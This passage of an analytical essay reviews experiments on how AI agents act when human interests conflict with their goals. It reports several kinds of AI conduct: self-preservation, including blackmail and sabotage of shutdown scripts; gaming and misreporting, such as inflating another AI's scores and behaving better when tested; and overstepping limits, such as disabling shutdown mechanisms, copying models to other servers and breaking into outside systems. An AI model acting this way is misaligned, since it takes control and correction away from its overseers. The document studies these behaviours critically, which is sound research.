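World meat production is about five times what it was in 1961, while the human population has not quite tripled. As people got richer, they had more money to spend both on protecting animals and on eating them. Many people do both, and someone may donate to a gorilla charity and buy a cheap chicken on the same day without feeling any conflict.

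Concern for animals seems to have grown fastest where acting on it required little sacrifice. Saving mountain gorillas takes a tiny part of the world's land, while giving every chicken a decent life would make a common food much more expensive. That fits Christiano and Greenblatt's claim that it matters a great deal how much AIs would have to give up to spare humanity. It also suggests that AIs might mistreat humans if they gained something by doing so.

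### How much one dominant species can show

All these cases involve many species of animal but only one dominant species. This makes the record look stronger than it is. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a simple rule for predicting from limited experience. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, and nothing else is known about how likely it is, the chance that it will happen next time is

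(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Humans are one case of a dominant species that did not leave weaker species in charge. By Laplace's rule, the chance that the next dominant species would act the same way is 2/3, only a little higher than the 1/2 it would be with no cases. The 161 lost mammals are not separate trials, because they all met the same kind of hunter, with the same appetites and sympathies. Counting them separately would wrongly raise the chance to 162/163, or more than 99 per cent.

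The record is more useful as evidence of what causes one species to displace another. Competition for land and food does not depend on human psychology, and it has displaced many species where humans were not among the competitors. Grey squirrels from North America have replaced red squirrels across most of England and Wales since people released them there in the nineteenth century. They rarely fight red squirrels, but they eat much of the same food and carry a virus that kills red squirrels. Anyone who expects AIs to want the same resources as humans can therefore cite many cases besides the human one.

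Protection out of affection is different, because humans are almost the only species known to go to great trouble to save others. Their example shows that a dominant species can do this, but gives very little idea of how often one would. Human societies also vary widely in how they treat animals. Hindus in much of India revere cows, while Texans eat them. Norway still hunts whales, but Australia took Japan to court to stop its whaling in the Antarctic. Indians and Texans are equally intelligent, so they must treat cows differently because of what they value and what they stand to gain.

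## How present AI systems act when human interests stand in the way

Researchers can put a present AI model into the same situation a thousand times and change one detail to see how it affects the result, which nobody can do with the meeting with the Neanderthals. Most of these experiments use language models working as *agents*, which means they can send emails, edit files and run commands as well as answer questions.

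### Blackmail in a staged office

The best-known tests are in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, from June 2025. A model handles email for an invented company and has a goal from its operators, such as helping American industry. It learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to replace it that afternoon. In many runs, the model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the blackmail rate reached 96 per cent in the worst cases. In a more extreme scenario, many models let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) says that essentially every model tested would attempt blackmail or corporate espionage.

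Anthropic varied the scenario to look for the cause of the blackmail. Most models still tried it when they had no assigned goal and their replacement would pursue the same aims. In their written reasoning, some models wrote that they had been good for the company, so replacing them must be bad. Others doubted that the new model's aims were the same, and some wrote that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a wish to survive, bad reasoning and distrust of the setup.

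Critics object that the story pushes the model towards blackmail. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes the AI as using blackmail when it had no other way to achieve its goal. A later experiment supports this objection. Gomez gave ten models an independent channel for raising concerns, and the blackmail rate fell from about 39 per cent to about 1 per cent, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (Hryszko, 2026).

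The wording of the instructions also matters. Google DeepMind found in March 2026 that earlier results depended largely on prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Without such language, which businesses almost never use, the risk of scheming or sabotage fell to almost nothing, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. Hryszko kept the model's goals and constraints the same and changed only how the instructions described its relationship with people. In Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of coercive responses fell from 41.5 to 19 per cent.

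He thinks this happened because training teaches models both to please users and to distrust them. The experiment doesn't establish that, and the other three models he tested coerced too rarely for him to measure a reduction. But the experiment does show that a few sentences can halve the rate of bad behaviour. That helps a company that writes its prompts carefully, but a population of AIs would meet prompts of every kind. If one prompt in a million created a situation like this one, and models misbehaved in 19 per cent of those cases, a billion prompts would still lead to 190 incidents.

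Newer models do much better on the original tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a safety report published with the model in September 2025, describes almost no behaviour of this kind. But the model often wrote that it was probably being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to that suspicion, misbehaviour rose in some of their tests. At least part of the improvement may therefore depend on the model recognising that it is being tested.

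### Requests to stop

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested more directly whether models resist shutdown. It gave them maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Some models sabotaged the script and carried on. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports that, in more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, the rate of resistance reached 97 per cent even when models were explicitly told not to interfere. When Palisade made it clearer that shutdown took priority over everything else, resistance fell but persisted in most models, and Grok 4 still interfered about 90 per cent of the time, according to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*.

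In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports a more reassuring result. Its own clarified instructions eliminated resistance to shutdown in Gemini 2.5 Pro and in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. When the team told the models to shut down only after finishing the problems, they complied perfectly. Gemini's written reasoning suggested that it often mistook the shutdown warning for part of a puzzle. The team compares this to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the next key will end the game early. Many players would assume they were supposed to find a way around the announcement.

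One reader found the original instructions clear enough. He wrote that if a teacher told a pupil to hand over his pen when someone came to take it, nobody would expect the pupil to hide it. Another reader argued that instrumental convergence predicts that an AI will resist shutdown to finish a task, even if it has no lasting wish to survive. He believed that banning this one kind of interference might leave many others that nobody had thought to ban.

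One of the investigators replied that the source of the goal matters a great deal. If models resist only to finish tasks that people give them, people can add a rule that outranks every task. If training has given models goals of their own, the rule may not hold. The maths problems test only the first kind of goal, so they can't settle this. But a clearer instruction was enough to override whatever drive to survive these models had, which makes it hard to claim that they had a strong and general one.

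A more recent study, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), tested whether agents stop when asked during ordinary work. It inserted requests to stop into recordings of agents writing and repairing software. It covered seven models and 150 tasks, with six versions of the request at ten points in each task, for a total of 63,000 tests. The agents could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from their real operator. They failed to stop in 0.8, 1.4 and 3.6 per cent of tests on the three sets of tasks. Two of the newest models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, failed in at most 0.3 per cent of tests on any set.

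When agents that carried on after an order to stop gave a reason, it was usually the task or doubts about the request. Kimi K3 confirmed that one order was genuine, then postponed stopping because its repair was "complete and unsubmitted". When another order said that its budget was nearly used up, it decided to work faster. In the recordings of real developers' sessions, 61 per cent of failures came after the agent had confirmed the order's signature. However, in nearly a fifth of the failures in those sessions, the agent agreed to stop but chose the wrong command, so the figures somewhat overstate defiance.

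The signature matters a lot. Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without it, and hid false orders to stop in files that the agents had to read. The results below are for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents perform by typing commands.

| Model | Ignored a real order, with signature check | Ignored an order, without check | Obeyed a false order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
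| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A model that stops readily for its operator will often stop for an impostor too if it can't check who gave the order. Humans are in charge only if AIs obey the right humans, so some apparent disobedience may be sensible caution. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned orders and none of the signed ones.

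Even a low failure rate could matter in a population of AIs. If each copy ignores a request with probability *r*, and the copies fail independently, the chance that all *n* of them stop is

(1 − r)ⁿ

With *r* at 0.003 and 100 copies, there is about a 26 per cent chance that at least one carries on. The operator could then ask again or cut the power. But copies of one model might fail together, because they would all be reading the same words.

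These tests measure only what an agent does after it receives the request. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending the request would get a perfect score.

### What models say they value

Some researchers ask models about their values instead of testing what they do. In *Utility Engineering* (February 2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues made models choose repeatedly between two outcomes, such as saving some number of people in one country or another. They then looked for a set of scores that would explain the choices. In their model, the chance of preferring *x* to *y* is

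P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where μ is an outcome's average score, σ is how much the score varies from one answer to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability. Larger models made more consistent choices, so such scores described them better.

The scores implied that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as highly as ten American ones. They also implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of certain people. A powerful AI that acted on such values would sideline people whenever their interests conflicted with those of AIs.

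The rates are less solid than they look. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the score for *N* lives is *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *a* measures how much the number of lives matters and *b* how much the model favours that group. If two groups have the same *a*, one life from the favoured group is worth

e^((b₂ − b₁) / a)

lives from the other. With *a* at 1 and a gap of 2.3 between the two values of *b*, the answer is about ten. But it is also about ten if *a* is 0.1 and the gap is only 0.23. A model that pays little attention to numbers can therefore seem to value one group ten times as highly when it has only a slight leaning. The choices were also forced. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2025 that models' apparent preferences can change with the format of the question, including whether a neutral answer is available.

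Another method is to check a model's judgments for inconsistency. *Existential Indifference* describes a benchmark in which a model decides whether a company should replace an old AI with a new one. The model is the old AI in one version and the new AI in the other. A biased model invents costs of switching when it would lose its place, and dismisses the same costs when it would gain one. This is better than asking the model whether it wants to survive, because only the model's role changes between versions. However, the benchmark still measures an opinion, and a model might argue for whichever side it has been given, as a lawyer would.

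Stated values can also change suddenly. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect did not appear when the user in the examples asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class.

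Betley and colleagues chose questions that brought out the effect, and the model gave normal answers most of the time. OpenAI researchers later reversed the change with a few hundred good examples. Even so, a small amount of bad training in one narrow skill changed what the model said about people in general, which weakens the hope that developers can build in care for people once and then rely on it.

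Models that give good answers may also still behave badly. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *SpecEval* that models often broke their developers' written rules, even when the same developer's model judged compliance.

### Favouring AI text and other AIs

AIs might disadvantage humans just by preferring what other AIs produce, even without hostile values. In *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), models chose between two consumer products or two academic papers, one described by a person and the other by a model. The 2025 published version added film summaries and used five models as both writers and judges. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports that every model chose the products GPT-4 had described between 77 and 95 per cent of the time, while human judges chose them 36 per cent of the time.

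Laurito and colleagues ran each comparison twice, with the order reversed, because some models tend to pick whatever comes first. This habit can hide a strong preference. Suppose a model picks the first item 80 per cent of the time whatever it says, and otherwise picks the AI's text 90 per cent of the time. The AI's text will win in

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

of the comparisons, which looks like a weak preference.

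The study's main weakness is its human comparison, though the models it tested are also old by now. In the 2024 version, the comparison relied on a small group of research assistants, who also preferred GPT-4's summaries of scientific papers to the authors' own. Laurito and colleagues therefore called the evidence of bias inconclusive for papers and clear only for products.

Żatuchin reanalysed the data to see whether models favour their own writing in particular, comparing cases in which a model judged its own text with those in which it judged another model's. For products, models chose their own text 78.8 per cent of the time and other models' text 77.5 per cent. Across all three kinds of text, the difference was about 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The study was large enough that it would probably have detected a 5-point difference. These models therefore favour a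 similar style of writing, with no sign that each favours its own text over other models'.

If AIs all favour AI-written text, people could be worse off than if each AI favoured only its own, since the biases of rival AIs would not cancel out. A person could avoid this disadvantage by having an AI write her advertisement or job application, which Laurito and colleagues compare to a tax on taking part in the market. She would also be handing one more small task to AI, the kind of delegation that Kulveit, who worked on both studies, describes in his account of gradual disempowerment.

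Models also seem to favour AI as a subject. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that models often put AI first when giving advice on careers, study and investment. Changing a job's title to one related to AI, with every other detail the same, raised models' salary predictions by about 10 per cent. This may only reflect years of excited writing about AI in their training data. Recommending a degree in AI is also very different from siding with AIs against people.

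In a March 2026 study, Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues gave AI models tasks, such as grading another AI's work, that would lead to the other AI's shutdown if done honestly. Nobody asked the models to protect the other AI, but Kahn reports that all seven sometimes did, by inflating its scores, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying the other AI to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when it had previously worked well with the other AI. Some models cheated only when they thought nobody was watching.

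Claude Haiku 4.5 objected openly instead. It refused to complete tasks that would get the other AI shut down, called doing so unethical and sometimes tried to change the user's mind. All seven models also gave some protection to AIs they had got on badly with. The presence of another AI could also make a model protect itself more. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 per cent of trials when another AI was present, compared with 1 per cent when it was alone.

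DeepMind's criticism of the blackmail tests doesn't apply directly here, because Song says that her prompts did not stress the importance of the task. But her team doesn't know why the models acted as they did. The models may have been imitating stories about loyal robots, or extending to AIs what they had learned about not harming people. The team has not yet tested whether the models would also cheat to save a human employee's job. If they would, the study would be evidence of a general reluctance to harm others rather than of favouritism towards AIs.

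Either result would be a problem for human authority. If a model lied to its operator out of kindness to someone, the operator would not be in charge of what happened. Boaz Barak's plan to have AIs monitor other AIs also depends on the monitors reporting failures honestly, even when that will get another AI shut down.

### Animals and weaker machines

How an AI treats other AIs may be a poor guide to how it would treat much weaker beings. Animals are a better comparison, and researchers have begun testing how models discuss them. In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Monika Jotautaitė, Lucius Caviola and colleagues gave models 1,003 statements that favoured some species over others. The models usually recognised the bias but rarely condemned it.

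Jotautaitė and colleagues also gave models questions that psychologists use with people. The models expressed slightly less prejudice against animals than people did, but were more likely to save one human over several animals. They showed no preference between a human and an animal described as having equal mental abilities, and tended to save the animal when it was the more capable of the two. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that models may rank beings by mental capacity rather than species.

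A model that consistently applied that rule, which favours humans over chickens, would also favour a superintelligence over humans, as Van Belle's principle of gradualism does. But this extrapolates a long way from a few hypothetical rescues. Ranking lives in an emergency is different from deciding who should hold power. Someone who would save a surgeon before a toddler in a fire does not usually think that surgeons may take toddlers' property.

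The models also copied human habits that have little to do with animals' mental capacity. They often wrote justifications for harming farmed animals but refused to write them for other animals. Pigs are at least as clever as dogs by many measures, so the difference probably comes from what people are used to eating. If models learn from human writing that usefulness can excuse harm, training on that writing is a less reliable way to make them kind than Christiano hopes.

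Artūrs Kanepajs and colleagues took a more practical approach in AnimalHarmBench, a benchmark also from 2025. It contains more than 4,000 questions, some taken from Reddit posts and others made by combining 50 kinds of animal with 50 situations. Other language models judge whether each answer makes harm to animals more or less likely. The results varied between models, animals and situations. If a judge has the same blind spots as the model it tests, it may miss the same harms. Neither project shows what a model would do if it ran a farm.

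The Shepherd Test is meant to examine how an AI treats weaker agents, using a household robot in charge of weaker machines as its example. Nobody appears to have run the test, and its scoring would need to be fixed first. Bouneffouf and colleagues call it crucial that an AI can justify how it treats weaker agents, but none of the four scores in their formula measures this, so an AI could pass without giving any justification.

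They suggest running the test with several language models, putting a more capable one in charge of less capable ones. Potter and colleagues' experiments partly resemble this, since one model has power over another and may spare it. But the models in those experiments had nothing to gain from the other AI's shutdown, so the results don't show what a model would do if sparing a weaker being meant giving up something it wanted.

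### From tests to far more capable systems

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. In one version of its blackmail experiment, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was being tested. A low rate of misbehaviour in tests can therefore hide a serious problem. Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 20 per cent of the situations it believes are real. Its misbehaviour rate would be 2 per cent in testing but could be 20 per cent in actual use.

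Researchers are trying to make tests harder to recognise. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that each of their recordings came from a test. The average was about 95 per cent or higher for the standard software tasks. For the real developers' sessions, it was 79 per cent, slightly below the 81 per cent for ordinary recordings of real use. This suggests that the better tests look fairly natural to outside judges, though the model taking the test might notice something they miss.

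In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went outside the permitted scope of a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent organisation, investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

That motive is close to the one in many of the shutdown tests, where agents ignored people to complete a task but showed no wish to hurt them. This is roughly the behavior one would expect from the argument for instrumental convergence, but on a small scale and for short-lived goals. It is much weaker evidence that present models have ambitions of their own that they would pursue across conversations.

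Good behaviour is harder to interpret than bad behaviour. Suppose an AI that accepts human authority would stop when told in 99.7 per cent of tests, while an AI that was only waiting until it was strong enough to disobey would stop in 99.5 per cent. Seeing it stop once changes the odds between these two possibilities by a factor of

0.997 / 0.995 ≈ 1.002

which is almost nothing. Even 100 such tests would change the odds by a factor of only about 1.2. The tests are much better at ruling out an AI that disobeys openly, such as one that would stop only half the time. To tell the first two apart, researchers would need other evidence, for instance from inside the model.

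Present models also depend on people to build their chips, supply their electricity and repair their data centres, so an AI that drove its operators away would not run for long. Models in tests can't gain much by resisting. A model that succeeds at blackmail in Anthropic's fictional scenario keeps its job at one company, while a superintelligence that pushed humans aside might gain control of the Earth. Greenblatt's question of whether an AI would give up a billionth of its resources to spare humanity doesn't apply to present models, because they own nothing.

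Researchers could describe such a situation to a model and ask it to choose, but its answer would only be another statement of its values. They could also simulate a world in which AIs no longer needed people and observe what the model did. However, the more power the simulation offered, the easier it would be for the model to infer that the situation wasn't real.
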